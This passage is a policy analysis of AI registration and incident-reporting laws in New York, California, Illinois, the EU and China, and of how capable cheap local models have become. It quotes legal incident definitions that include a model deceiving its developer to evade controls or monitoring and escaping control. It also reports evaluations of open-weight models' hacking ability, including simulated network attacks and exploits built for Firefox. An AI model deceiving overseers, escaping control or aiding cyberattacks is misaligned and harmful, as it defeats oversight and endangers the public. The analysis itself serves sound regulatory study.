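# Registration and reporting rules for AI capabilities that are cheap and hard to observe

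## What does a registration or reporting rule need in order to work?

Governments monitor hazardous technologies largely by requiring people to report on them. A company that runs a nuclear plant, sells medical devices or stores dangerous pathogens must give an authority its name, address and some account of what it holds, and for some activities it must ask permission first. In recent years researchers and lawmakers have proposed similar duties for artificial intelligence (AI), and several are now law. Most of them concern very large AI models, which only a few companies can afford to build. It is much less clear whether such duties can work for AI that runs on an ordinary computer. The first difficulty is that these rules work only if what they cover has certain properties.

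Uranium enrichment is the favourable case because it is relatively easy to observe. It takes gas centrifuges, fast-spinning machines linked in long chains, and a plant may need thousands of them. The Institute for Science and International Security (2025), a research group that follows nuclear programmes, counted almost 22,000 at Iran's three enrichment sites before military attacks destroyed or disabled them all. Three sites are few enough for inspectors to visit. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states use nuclear material only for peaceful purposes, says its inspectors made more than 3,000 field checks in 2024, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations of every kind. But even when plants are this visible, inspectors depend on the state's cooperation. The IAEA (2026) reports that it warned Iran in January that it could not rule out a diversion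 of nuclear material without declarations about the affected plants and access to verify them.

A language model on a laptop is a file that needs no special building, works without an internet connection, and can be copied onto a memory stick. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) contrasts this with passing on a nuclear programme, which means moving reactors, fuel and centrifuges. The same model may also help a chemist find a medicine or a terrorist make a neurotoxin, so an inspector who found the file would still not know what its owner meant to do with it. Models of this sort "resemble encryption more than centrifuges", according to *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026). In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) thinks nuclear-style governance may suit AI that requires substantial resources and has physical assets to monitor. For AI that is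 accessible and still very risky, he looks to genetic engineering instead, and he urges caution about copying the way governments dealt with encryption.

### What a model consists of

Developers make a language model by running text through a large network of adjustable numbers and correcting the numbers until the network predicts the text well. The finished numbers are the model's weights, and whoever has the file of weights has the model. Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to produce the weights, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) explains that regulators often use this measure because it bears directly on what a model can do. Inference is running the finished model to get answers, and a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computing used in training.

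A frontier model is one of the most capable of its time. Some developers keep a model's weights on their own machines and let customers send it questions. Others release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and run. Meta, for example, published the weights of Llama 3 but kept back the training data and code. People can then use, alter and share the weights without limit, which *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats as the central difficulty in making such models safe.

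Fine-tuning alters an existing model through further training, at a small fraction of the original cost. It can add a skill or remove a safeguard. Distillation is a cheap way to imitate a stronger model by training a smaller or cheaper one on its outputs. The new model gains some of the stronger model's ability even though its own training uses little compute.

### Four kinds of duty

Registration requires people or organizations to tell an authority that they have, make or operate something, but not to get its permission. Food facilities that supply the American market, for example, give the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) their name, address, contact details and the categories of food they handle. The FDA can use this information to contact a facility when something goes wrong, but not to determine whether its food is safe.

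Licensing bans an activity until an authority permits it. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of vaccines. A vaccine maker must send the FDA its laboratory and clinical studies, information about the manufacturer and a draft label, then wait for a review and perhaps an inspection. The FDA learns whether the evidence meets its standard before the vaccine goes on sale.

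Incident reporting is a duty to tell an authority about a harmful or dangerous event after it happens. Makers and importers of medical devices, for example, must report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The FDA learns from these reports how devices fail in ordinary use, which it could not have learned from a form filled in beforehand.

Tracking means keeping an ongoing record of where a thing is, who holds it or how it is used. Under the US Federal Select Agent Program, laboratories that handle listed pathogens and toxins report which ones they hold and who has access to them. Inspectors verify these reports, so the government knows where the material is and who could take it.

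Labels such as "registration" and "licence" don't reliably show what a law does. American pesticide "registration" is effectively a licence, because officials weigh costs and benefits before granting approval. A registry that accepts every applicant but makes it illegal to use anything unregistered falls somewhere between registration and licensing.

### From the rule to a result

All four duties depend on the same steps. Lawmakers have to define what must be registered or reported and identify who owes the duty. The authority has to find out about these things, notice when someone fails to comply, and be able to act on what it knows. Low cost, free copying and secrecy undermine different steps.

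Definition is easy when the thing has a weight. The European Union's chemicals regulation, REACH, applies to substances that a firm makes or imports in quantities above one tonne a year, and a firm can settle the matter with a scale. For AI the natural test would be dangerous capability, but Guha and colleagues point out that researchers have no agreed way to measure it, and that fine-tuning, clever prompting or added software tools can push a model over the line after a regulator has found it below. McKernon and colleagues therefore fall back on stand-ins. Their illustrative registry would take in any model that meets one of these conditions:

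- training compute of at least 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros), the figure in President Biden's executive order of 2023, since revoked;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data, a token being a word or piece of a word;
- at least 10^12 active parameters, meaning weights in use while the model runs;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the model was trained mainly on data from a high-risk field such as biological weapons or cyberattack, or has been shown to make work in such a field easier.

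McKernon and colleagues chose their thresholds to exclude every model deployed before January 2024 and to catch the next generation. Such thresholds keep a regulator's list short by leaving out nearly all small models. Guha and colleagues object that better methods keep bringing frontier abilities to smaller models, so regulators must keep lowering any size threshold. McKernon and colleagues concede that their criteria will need continual revision.

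It is easy to identify who must register or report for a plant, because a plant has an operator. It is manageable for a company's model too, although one name may cover many versions. OpenAI's GPT-3 was a family of eight models at publication and later grew to at least fifty. McKernon and colleagues would let a developer register such a family once and file a full new entry only when a version exceeds its predecessors by, say, 20% in size, training compute or data. That works while one company makes all the versions, but once the weights are public, anyone can make more. In a count that is now old, Guha and colleagues found over 120,000 models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. They warn that if even a small share of these needed registering, the forms could overwhelm the people meant to read them.

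McKernon and colleagues would require developers to register a model before giving the public access to it, which is how the authority would learn that it exists. This timing suits a company launching a product. But someone who downloads published weights, fine-tunes them and uses the result privately never gives the public access, and so never has to register. Lawmakers could extend the duty to private use, but they would then have to explain it to the general public, because it could apply to anyone with a laptop.

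Someone other than the person breaking the rule must be able to detect the violation. Nuclear regulators send inspectors. For commercial AI, McKernon and colleagues would have customers do much of the checking, by requiring any business that uses a qualifying model to verify that it is on the register. They compare this with know-your-customer checks, in which banks must verify who their clients are, and with the requirement that pharmacies confirm a prescription comes from a licensed practitioner. They also accept that the method works best between businesses and that prosecuting individual users would be a poor use of public money. In the laptop case, there may be no customer, and no supplier after the download, so nobody to check.

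Finally, the authority must be able to act. If a company finds a dangerous ability in a model that it runs on its own machines, it can shut off access until it has fixed the problem. An open-weight model has no single point at which access can be shut off, McKernon and colleagues note, and other people may already have copies. The authority may therefore be unable to act even if the developer registered on time, filled in every field truthfully and reported the fault the same day.

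These problems affect tracking most, because a record of where a file is becomes false as soon as someone copies it. They affect incident reporting least, because a company can report a break-in to its systems without knowing who holds which model. However, the company may be unable to say which model was involved, or whether one was.

### The case for a registry of AI models

The proposal for a national register of large models goes back to Hadfield, Cuéllar and O’Reilly's *It’s Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). They proposed it because governments knew only what companies chose to disclose about these models. Developers of models above a threshold set slightly beyond GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model, would confidentially describe each model's size, training methods, training data and known capabilities. Deploying or using an unregistered model above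 the threshold would be unlawful.

McKernon and colleagues, including Hadfield, developed this into a full design a year later. Their registry is meant to let governments monitor frontier AI, support enforcement by showing which models fall under which law, and help legislators write new rules aimed at particular capabilities or characteristics. It would also build expertise in public agencies, whose staff would have to learn to read the entries. Developers would report information they mostly have already, including security measures and the results of any safety tests they have run, and would confirm or update it twice a year. McKernon and colleagues propose no licence or compulsory test because they think the science of testing models is too immature to support either. Fines would be a percentage of annual turnover.

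A registry is a persuasive plan for learning about a handful of large companies, and it would help with monitoring, lawmaking and expertise even if only the willing signed up. It would help less with enforcement. McKernon and colleagues suggest that a registry would help to identify breaches of existing law, such as the restrictions on developing biological weapons. It might do so when a registered company breaks such a law through carelessness, but a person determined to make a weapon has no reason to register.

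### Feasibility

Guha and colleagues are more sceptical, although one of them, Cuéllar, co-wrote the 2023 proposal and collaborated on the 2024 design. They examine four tools (disclosure to the public, registration with the government, licensing and auditing) and ask of each whether the technology exists to carry it out and whether the government has the staff and powers to run it.

A disclosure rule depends heavily on whether anyone can verify what has been disclosed. When US agencies had to publish inventories of their own AI uses, Customs and Border Protection at first left out a facial-recognition system it used heavily. Registration has the problems of definition and volume already described, and developers may also try to avoid it. After the United States banned exports of powerful chips to China, Nvidia designed slower chips that fell below the limit. A developer could similarly tune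 a model to fail the test that would trigger registration while keeping the capability the test was meant to detect.

Licensing has the same problems and also requires a standard for applicants to meet. Car regulators can design a crash test because they know what crashes look like, but a general-purpose model has no single task to test. Regulators would also have to decide which of the model's frequent updates need a new licence. Licensing does work for narrow uses, and the FDA had approved 950 medical devices containing AI by August 2024. Guha and colleagues still judge AI licensing particularly easy to evade, especially for developers abroad. Auditing, an independent check that a system performs as its maker claims, lacks both settled standards and an established profession of auditors.

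A reporting rule needs an agency willing to enforce it, as clinical trials in the United States show. Sponsors must record their results in a federal database, and late reporting can cost them thousands of dollars a day. Yet almost 55% of the trials in one sample breached the reporting rules, and officials had avoided punishing anyone. The sponsors were identifiable, their duty was clear, and none of the breaches involved hiding.

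This is slightly at odds with Guha and colleagues' preference for adverse event reporting, which they favour partly because it demands little technical or institutional capacity. The duty that the trial sponsors neglected was also a reporting duty. Their stronger argument is that incident reports reveal risks nobody thought to put on a form. They add that regulators will find such reports hard to use unless they can tell which system each one refers to. A register supplies the names, so sceptics and advocates of registries each need the instrument the other prefers.

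### Accidents and misuse

Much of the disagreement goes away when two aims are separated. One is to prevent accidents by cooperative developers, such as a company that would rather not release a dangerous model, may not know that it has one, and will answer a regulator's letter. The other is to prevent misuse by people who hide. A rule can work well against accidents and do nothing to prevent misuse, so the fact that companies file their forms is little evidence that the rule stops people who would never file.

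Hadfield and colleagues expected most if not all compliance to come from people who mean no harm. They argued that this was useful in itself, because those who evade an easy requirement mark themselves out for scrutiny. The argument holds for a large model on sale to the public, since anyone can compare the market with the register, but it fails for an unregistered model on a private laptop that nobody else sees. Newer schemes depend just as heavily on willing participants. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a proposal by Werbach for registering AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on someone's behalf, in which those who register gain legal protections. This gives a business that fears a lawsuit a reason to register, but gives a fraudster hardly any.

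Open-weight release combines the two problems, because a developer that cooperates with the authority may supply models to people who hide from it. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, acknowledges that misuse is hard to monitor after release and steers developers of open-weight models towards safeguards and documentation beforehand. McKernon and colleagues likewise want open models to meet higher standards before deployment. Both approaches focus on the period before release, when the authority is still dealing with a developer that will respond to it, and neither gives the authority any control over copies already in circulation.

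## Which AI registration and reporting rules exist, and whom do they cover?

California, New York and Illinois have AI laws that use the kind of compute threshold McKernon and colleagues proposed. All three impose duties on developers who train a model with more than 10^26 operations. California's law has been in force since January 2026, and the other two take effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union (EU) sets a lower threshold for its notification rule, and it also requires companies to register some AI systems in a database based on their purpose, regardless of size. China requires some providers of public AI services to file with a regulator.

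### New York's register of developers

On 10 November 2026 New York opened an online portal where large AI developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic must register by 1 January 2027, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires this registration. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, known as DIGIT, administers the Act and will receive the filings.

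Only "large frontier developers" must register under the Act. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or started to train, a frontier model, which is a general-purpose model trained using more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together took in more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The model must also have some link to New York, but it is enough that it operates partly in the state. The National Law Review points out that a headquarters elsewhere does not by itself put a company outside the law. Accredited New York universities are exempt for academic research.

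To register, a company files a disclosure statement listing its names, addresses, three contact people and main owners. For a private company, the main owners are anyone holding 5% or more. The company must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if a model's ownership changes or the information in the statement changes. DIGIT publishes a list of the companies that have filed, and those companies share the cost of running the scheme.

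The result is a register of companies. The Act's list of information for the statement omits the names of a company's models, as well as the size, training compute and training data that McKernon and colleagues wanted in a registry, although DIGIT may ask for more. New York goes further than their design in one respect. They would have required registration before public access, whereas a large developer in New York may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model without a current statement on file, even if it uses the model only internally. This ban makes the scheme look a little like licensing, but the Act sets no standard that a model must meet before its developer can file.

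New York gave few details about how it would deal with a company that failed to register, and a spokesperson declined to explain, The Paypers reports. Under the statute, DIGIT may impose a penalty of $1,000 for each day without a proper filing, plus any unpaid share of the costs, after notice and a hearing. The daily penalty would total $365,000 over a full year, less than 0.1% of annual revenue for even the smallest company in scope. The state may have a stronger option, because the Act separately allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one when a large developer fails to submit a required document, which arguably includes the disclosure statement. The Attorney General, who would bring those cases, announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November.

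### Reports about models and incidents

The Act also requires every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, to report critical safety incidents and to publish a short transparency report when it releases a model. The transparency report includes details such as the release date, intended uses and any restrictions. Large frontier developers must also publish and follow a safety framework, and summarise their risk assessments in each transparency report. Every three months, they must send DIGIT a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models.

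Press accounts often miss this division. Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026), for example, presents the law as one for companies with revenue above $500 million. The law also covers smaller frontier developers, but its million-dollar penalties apply only "where a large frontier developer" breaks the rules. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a frontier model must report incidents to the state, but the Act provides no fine if it fails to.

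A developer has 72 hours to report an incident, counted from when it determines that one has happened or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow, and covers four things:

- someone gains access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results;
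- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results;
- a frontier model deceives its developer in order to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

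Under the theft heading, a developer has to report stolen weights only once somebody has been hurt. This is a serious gap, because thieves could have made any number of copies of a dangerous model by then. The 72-hour deadline is also less useful for open-weight models. A developer that runs a model for its customers can check its own records when something goes wrong, but one that has published the weights may learn of an incident only if somebody tells it.

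Members of the public can also report incidents, which could bring in information that developers lack or would prefer not to disclose. DIGIT must review reports from developers, but it only "may" review those from the public. Every kind of incident in the RAISE Act's definition involves a frontier model, so using a small model to plan a poisoning would not count as a critical safety incident.

### California and Illinois

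New York took most of its definitions from California. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), better known as SB 53, uses the same tests of 10^26 operations and $500 million, and the same four kinds of incident. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, developers who meet only the compute test have a lighter duty, which is to publish a high-level transparency report. California has no register of developers, but its large developers must send quarterly risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services, so the office will know who they are if they comply.

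Developers in California must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it, compared with three days in New York. Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when there is imminent danger. The law firm McGuireWoods (2025) puts California's maximum penalty at $1 million per violation and notes that only the Attorney General can seek it. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised information about the incidents each year, which should eventually give outsiders some idea of whether the requirement produces useful reports.

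California's law leaves out smaller models, but legislators acknowledge in its opening findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law encourages frontier developers to report incidents involving their less powerful models but does not require it. It also has the state's Department of Technology advise the Legislature on whether the law's definitions need updating.

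Illinois' governor signed that state's version, SB 315, on 6 July 2026. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, and from that day a large developer needs a disclosure statement on file, much as in New York. The duty to publish a safety framework begins on 1 January 2028. The yearly audit also begins then, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer if that is later. The law firm Wilson Sonsini also describes two stages, while The Paypers and Infobae mention independent audits alongside a start date of the beginning of 2027.

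The audit is Illinois' main addition. An outside auditor with no financial interest in the company must check whether it has complied with the framework and transparency rules, and must be able to see unredacted documents. The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report. The audit provides some of the checking that a disclosure rule alone lacks, although Guha and colleagues' doubts about AI auditing also apply here. Illinois otherwise follows New York closely, with 72-hour incident reports, penalties of up to $1 million and then $3 million for large developers, and $1,000 a day for failing to file. Companies must renew their disclosure statements every year, instead of every two years as in New York.

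### Federal policy

The states have acted without an equivalent federal law. President Biden's 2023 executive order created a federal reporting requirement for the largest models, using the threshold of 10^26 operations that the states later adopted, but that requirement ended when the order was revoked. President Trump's administration has since discouraged the states from imposing their own requirements. Mondaq's *New York Enacts RAISE Act For AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* describes an order of 11 December 2025 that directs federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard".

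A further executive order, of 2 June 2026, sets up voluntary government access to models before their release and, by its terms, authorises no mandatory licensing. Early access could reveal more about a model than a form would, but developers can decline to take part without breaking any rule. The order therefore helps mainly with accidents by cooperative developers.

If the federal government later adopts an incident-reporting rule at least as strict as theirs, New York and Illinois can each designate it, and developers can then meet that state's reporting duty by following the federal rule. Illinois will accept only a federal rule that also requires independent audits.

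### The European Union and China

The EU's AI Act brings AI into a public authority's records in two separate ways, one of which depends on training compute. A company must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, when a general-purpose model passes 10^25 operations of training compute or when the company learns that it will. The law presumes that a model trained with this much compute has capabilities that could pose risks across the whole EU. The threshold is a tenth of the American one, so a developer may have to notify the Commission about a model that none of the three state laws covers.

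The other route depends on how a system is used. The Act treats AI systems as high-risk when companies or authorities use them in certain sensitive areas, such as hiring or law enforcement, whatever the size of the model or the provider. Providers must register these systems in an EU database. A two-person company that fine-tunes a small open-weight model to rank job applicants therefore provides a high-risk system.

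A provider may conclude that its system is not high-risk even though it is used in a sensitive area, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The EU amended the Act in 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission wanted to stop requiring providers to register these self-assessed systems, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The final text keeps the duty but asks for less information, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), and providers must still document their reasoning. Without the duty to register, the authorities would have no list of these self-assessments to check.

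Digital Policy Alert's *Council of the European Union adopted Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* records that the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted the amendments on 29 June. They entered into force on 27 July. They also postponed the main high-risk obligations from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already subject to safety law. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* notes that providers must report serious incidents directly to the EU's AI Office when that office has exclusive authority over the high-risk system.

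China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public. This boundary is workable for a regulator because users have to be able to find a public service.

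### Whose compute counts?

The American laws are simple to apply to a company that trains its own model from scratch, but harder to apply to one that starts with someone else's. Under all three state laws, the compute total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The likely purpose is to stop a developer from splitting one large training effort into stages that each stay below the limit. But the wording raises the question of whether a small firm must count the compute used to train a model it downloads.

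For small models the answer makes no difference. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations per weight for each token of training data. A model with 30 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens, therefore takes

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 2.7 × 10^24 operations,

which is about one thirty-seventh of the American threshold. If a firm then fine-tunes all the weights on 100 million tokens of its own, it adds around 1.8 × 10^19 operations, or less than a hundred-thousandth of the original amount. The total stays far below 10^26 whether or not the firm has to count the original run.

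The answer does matter if the firm downloads a very large open-weight model, say one trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. Counting the original run puts the fine-tuned version above the threshold, so it looks like a frontier model. But New York and California define a frontier *developer* as a person who has trained a frontier model and "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute for that model. A firm that has used 10^19 operations does not naturally fit that definition, so the better reading is that it has no duties under either state's law.

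The Illinois law leaves those words out. It defines a frontier developer as anyone who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition of a frontier model, which counts the original training run. This could be read as covering the small firm, but one could equally argue that the firm only modified a model someone else trained. For the New York law, the National Law Review advises companies to record their computing assumptions and look closely at any fine-tuning. That advice would be sensible in Illinois too.

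Even on the broad reading, the consequences for the small firm would be modest. It would have to report any critical safety incident within 72 hours, and it would have to publish a basic transparency report only if it made the model available to others. Its revenue is too low for the registration requirement or the main penalties to apply.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 also covered models made by distilling a frontier model, if the compute cost more than $5 million, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. But the duties fell only on developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models, so the clause would have covered cheaper models from rich companies but not similar models from a small firm. The final version has no distillation clause. Hochul signed it on 27 March 2026 after negotiations with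 lawmakers, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 suggest treating a firm that modifies a model as the provider of a new general-purpose model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 30-billion-weight model above, a third would be 9 × 10^23 operations, about 50,000 times what the small firm used.

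### Three cases compared

These regimes are easiest to compare by applying each to the same three cases. The first is a large laboratory that has trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, earns more than $500 million a year and sells access to the public. The second is a small firm that earns far less and sells a product based on an open-weight model it has lightly fine-tuned. The third is a person who runs a model with fewer than 30 billion weights on a personal computer at home, for private purposes.

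| Regime | Large laboratory | Small firm that fine-tunes an open-weight model | Person running a low-compute model at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York, from 1 January 2027 | Must register, publish a safety framework and transparency reports, send quarterly risk summaries, and report incidents within 72 hours | No duty if total compute is at most 10^26 operations; probably none above it | No duty |
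| California, in force | Similar duties without registration; 15 days to report incidents | Same as New York | No duty |
| Illinois, from 1 January 2027 | Must register and report incidents within 72 hours; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | No duty if total compute is at most 10^26 operations; unclear above it | No duty |
| US executive order of June 2026 | May give access before release | No duty | No duty |
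| EU | Must notify the Commission above 10^25 operations, and register any high-risk system it provides | Must register a high-risk system, whatever the model's size; notification very unlikely | No duty for purely personal use |
| China | Must assess and file a public service that could influence opinion | Same, if it offers such a service | No duty |

The large laboratory has to file something almost everywhere, and would be easy to identify even without a register. Whether the small firm has to file depends mostly on whether the rules are based on compute or on use. The EU and China can enforce their rules against it because its product is on the market, where a customer, competitor or official might notice that it is missing from the records. If the firm used the same model internally for an undeclared purpose, anyone outside would be much less likely to notice.

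A person who runs a model at home falls outside all of these regimes. The state laws apply to people who train models above the threshold, and running a model does not count as training it. New York's daily penalty does mention "any person" who operates a "large frontier model", a term the Act never defines, but the penalty is for failing to make a filing required only of large developers. The EU exempts people who use AI systems for purely personal, non-professional purposes, and China's measures cover services to the public. If the person were planning a crime, the criminal law would apply, but the authorities would not have learned of the model through any of these registration or reporting rules.

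## How cheap and how hard to observe have AI capabilities become?

None of these laws applies to a person who runs a model at home. How much this matters depends on how capable a model a home computer can run. In August 2025, the research group Epoch AI estimated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as capable as the world's best had been 6 to 12 months earlier.

### What a home computer can run

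Memory is the main limit on running models at home, because a model runs quickly only if all its weights fit on the graphics card. Epoch AI assumed that users compress the weights to about half a byte each. A model with 40 billion weights then fills about two-thirds of the memory on an Nvidia RTX 5090, and most of the rest goes to the text the model is working on and to supporting software. Epoch AI compared the best open-weight models within this limit with the best models of any kind, and averaged the time gap between the two trends.

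The lag was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, and a little over 7 months on two sets of exam-style questions. It was 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks (standard tests for comparing models), so the lag in real use may be somewhat longer. The LM Arena result fits this warning, since it is harder to prepare a model for voters' own questions than for a published test.

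As of late November 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of its work on the subject, included no newer edition of this estimate. A September 2026 report by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, suggests that fitting a model onto one chip still means losing a good deal of capability. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, the best open-weight model that fits on a single graphics chip (GPU) scored 40 in Mozilla's comparison, 23 points below the top score, while the best one that fits on a server was 10 points below it.

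Small models have still improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* tracks the best open-weight models that run on a MacBook Pro with 128 gigabytes of memory. In May 2024 the best of them scored 10 on version 4.0 of the Artificial Analysis index. Two years later a model with only 27 billion weights scored 46 on the same version. (Scores can shift between versions, so Mozilla's lower figure in September doesn't mean that small models got worse.)

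People who try these models on real work report similar results. *LLMs running on my laptop can drive coding agents now* (Couch, 2026) describes a small test of whether a model can carry out a programming task as an agent. No model that ran comfortably on Couch's laptop had succeeded four months earlier, but by April 2026 two succeeded 90% of the time, in the same range as the larger commercial models Couch tried. For *What a Local LLM Can Do in 2026*, Lasn (2026) ran three sizes of Google's Gemma 4 on a laptop and found that they handled routine jobs, such as pulling facts out of sentences, almost perfectly but were less reliable on precise work. The smallest got at most three of six text-search patterns right, and the largest wrote worse code when Lasn let it reason first. Each report covers one person's trials on one machine, but they suggest that such models are useful to somebody willing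 to check their answers.

### Larger open-weight models

The gap is smaller for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by four months on average. They were 8 points behind on its combined index of model ability, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag had been around three months in October 2025, so open-weight models were not catching up over that period.

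Figures like these also depend on when models are released. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days since a publicly available closed model first matched each open-weight model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model appearing. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at release. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private, in which case the true lag is longer.

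Anyone can download models of this kind, but very few people can run them at home. Tom's Hardware reports that the file for Kimi K3, an earlier Moonshot model, is about 1.56 terabytes and that Mozilla recommends running it on at least 64 AI chips. Someone without that hardware has to rent it or pay a company that hosts the model. The four-month gap therefore applies to what a well-equipped organisation can run privately, and the 6-to-12-month estimate to what a person with a gaming card can run.

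General test scores may also be a poor guide to dangerous skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, puts the gap in hacking ability between leading open-weight models and the frontier at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also tested models on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model almost seven months older.

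The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a model that succeeds in them might still fail against a well-guarded company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. It cautions that its result does not predict whether open-weight models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

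Later results cast doubt on whether the gap is still closing. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the cyber gap at 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, the successor to the model AISI tested. A joint British and American test of Kimi K3, described in The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, found it better than GLM-5.2 at offensive cyber tasks but well behind the leading American models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from helping.

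Even a model several months behind the frontier can do damage cheaply. AISI estimates that one long run on its simulated network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. Epoch AI reports that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users.

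### Falling prices

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate how fast the price of a fixed level of ability falls. They calculated what it cost to run each model through a benchmark, by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price on the market. They then fitted an equation of this form:

log(price) = a + b × score + c × time

The score is on a scale that stretches out differences near 0% and 100%, and c measures how price changes over time for models with the same score. For the models that offered the best value at each date, the price of a given score fell by a factor of about 5 to 10 a year between April 2024 and November 2025. At that rate, a job that costs $1,000 today would cost $100 to $200 in a year. The decline was nearly half as fast when Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value. The estimate for programming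 is based on 21 data points.

Part of the fall in price comes from cheaper chips and competition between sellers, neither of which lets a computer someone already owns do more. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a factor of about 3 a year to better methods, which do let the same laptop do more each year.

Meanwhile, the cost of running the newest frontier models rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because they are larger and work through more text before they answer. A new ability therefore tends to be expensive at first and cheap soon afterwards. In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* put the average cost of a test task at $2.75 for Claude Fable, then among the most capable models, and $0.04 for DeepSeek's best.

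### What a harmful campaign would need

*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) connects these trends to misuse. Puri, a researcher at the American policy institute RAND, collected test results for more than 5,000 open models on Hugging Face and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks to get an overall score. For a given score and date, Puri took the 25th-percentile size of all the models that had beaten the score, meaning that about a quarter of them were smaller. By this measure, the size needed to score 35% fell about tenfold in a year, and the sizes needed for four other scores between 30% and 50% also fell considerably.

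The paper is dated January 2026, but its data come from a leaderboard that Epoch AI says ended in February 2025, so the tenfold fall must have happened before then. The best model on the leaderboard scored only 52%, and Puri accepts that developers may have tuned some models to the tests. The newer laptop results suggest the same trend, but the tenfold figure does not measure the current rate.

Puri also simulated the computing needed for four harmful campaigns, using only models with fewer than 30 billion weights. Each campaign follows a real case. Puri broke it down into pieces of text, images and audio, and measured how much work a V100, an older Nvidia data-centre chip, had to do to produce each piece. The required computing speed is then

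speed = total operations for all the pieces ÷ time available

and a similar sum gives the required memory speed. Puri repeated the calculation many times with different settings, and widened the results tenfold in both directions to allow for tasks left out and for more efficient software. In the table, the last column divides the largest amount of material by the shortest time in Puri's settings.

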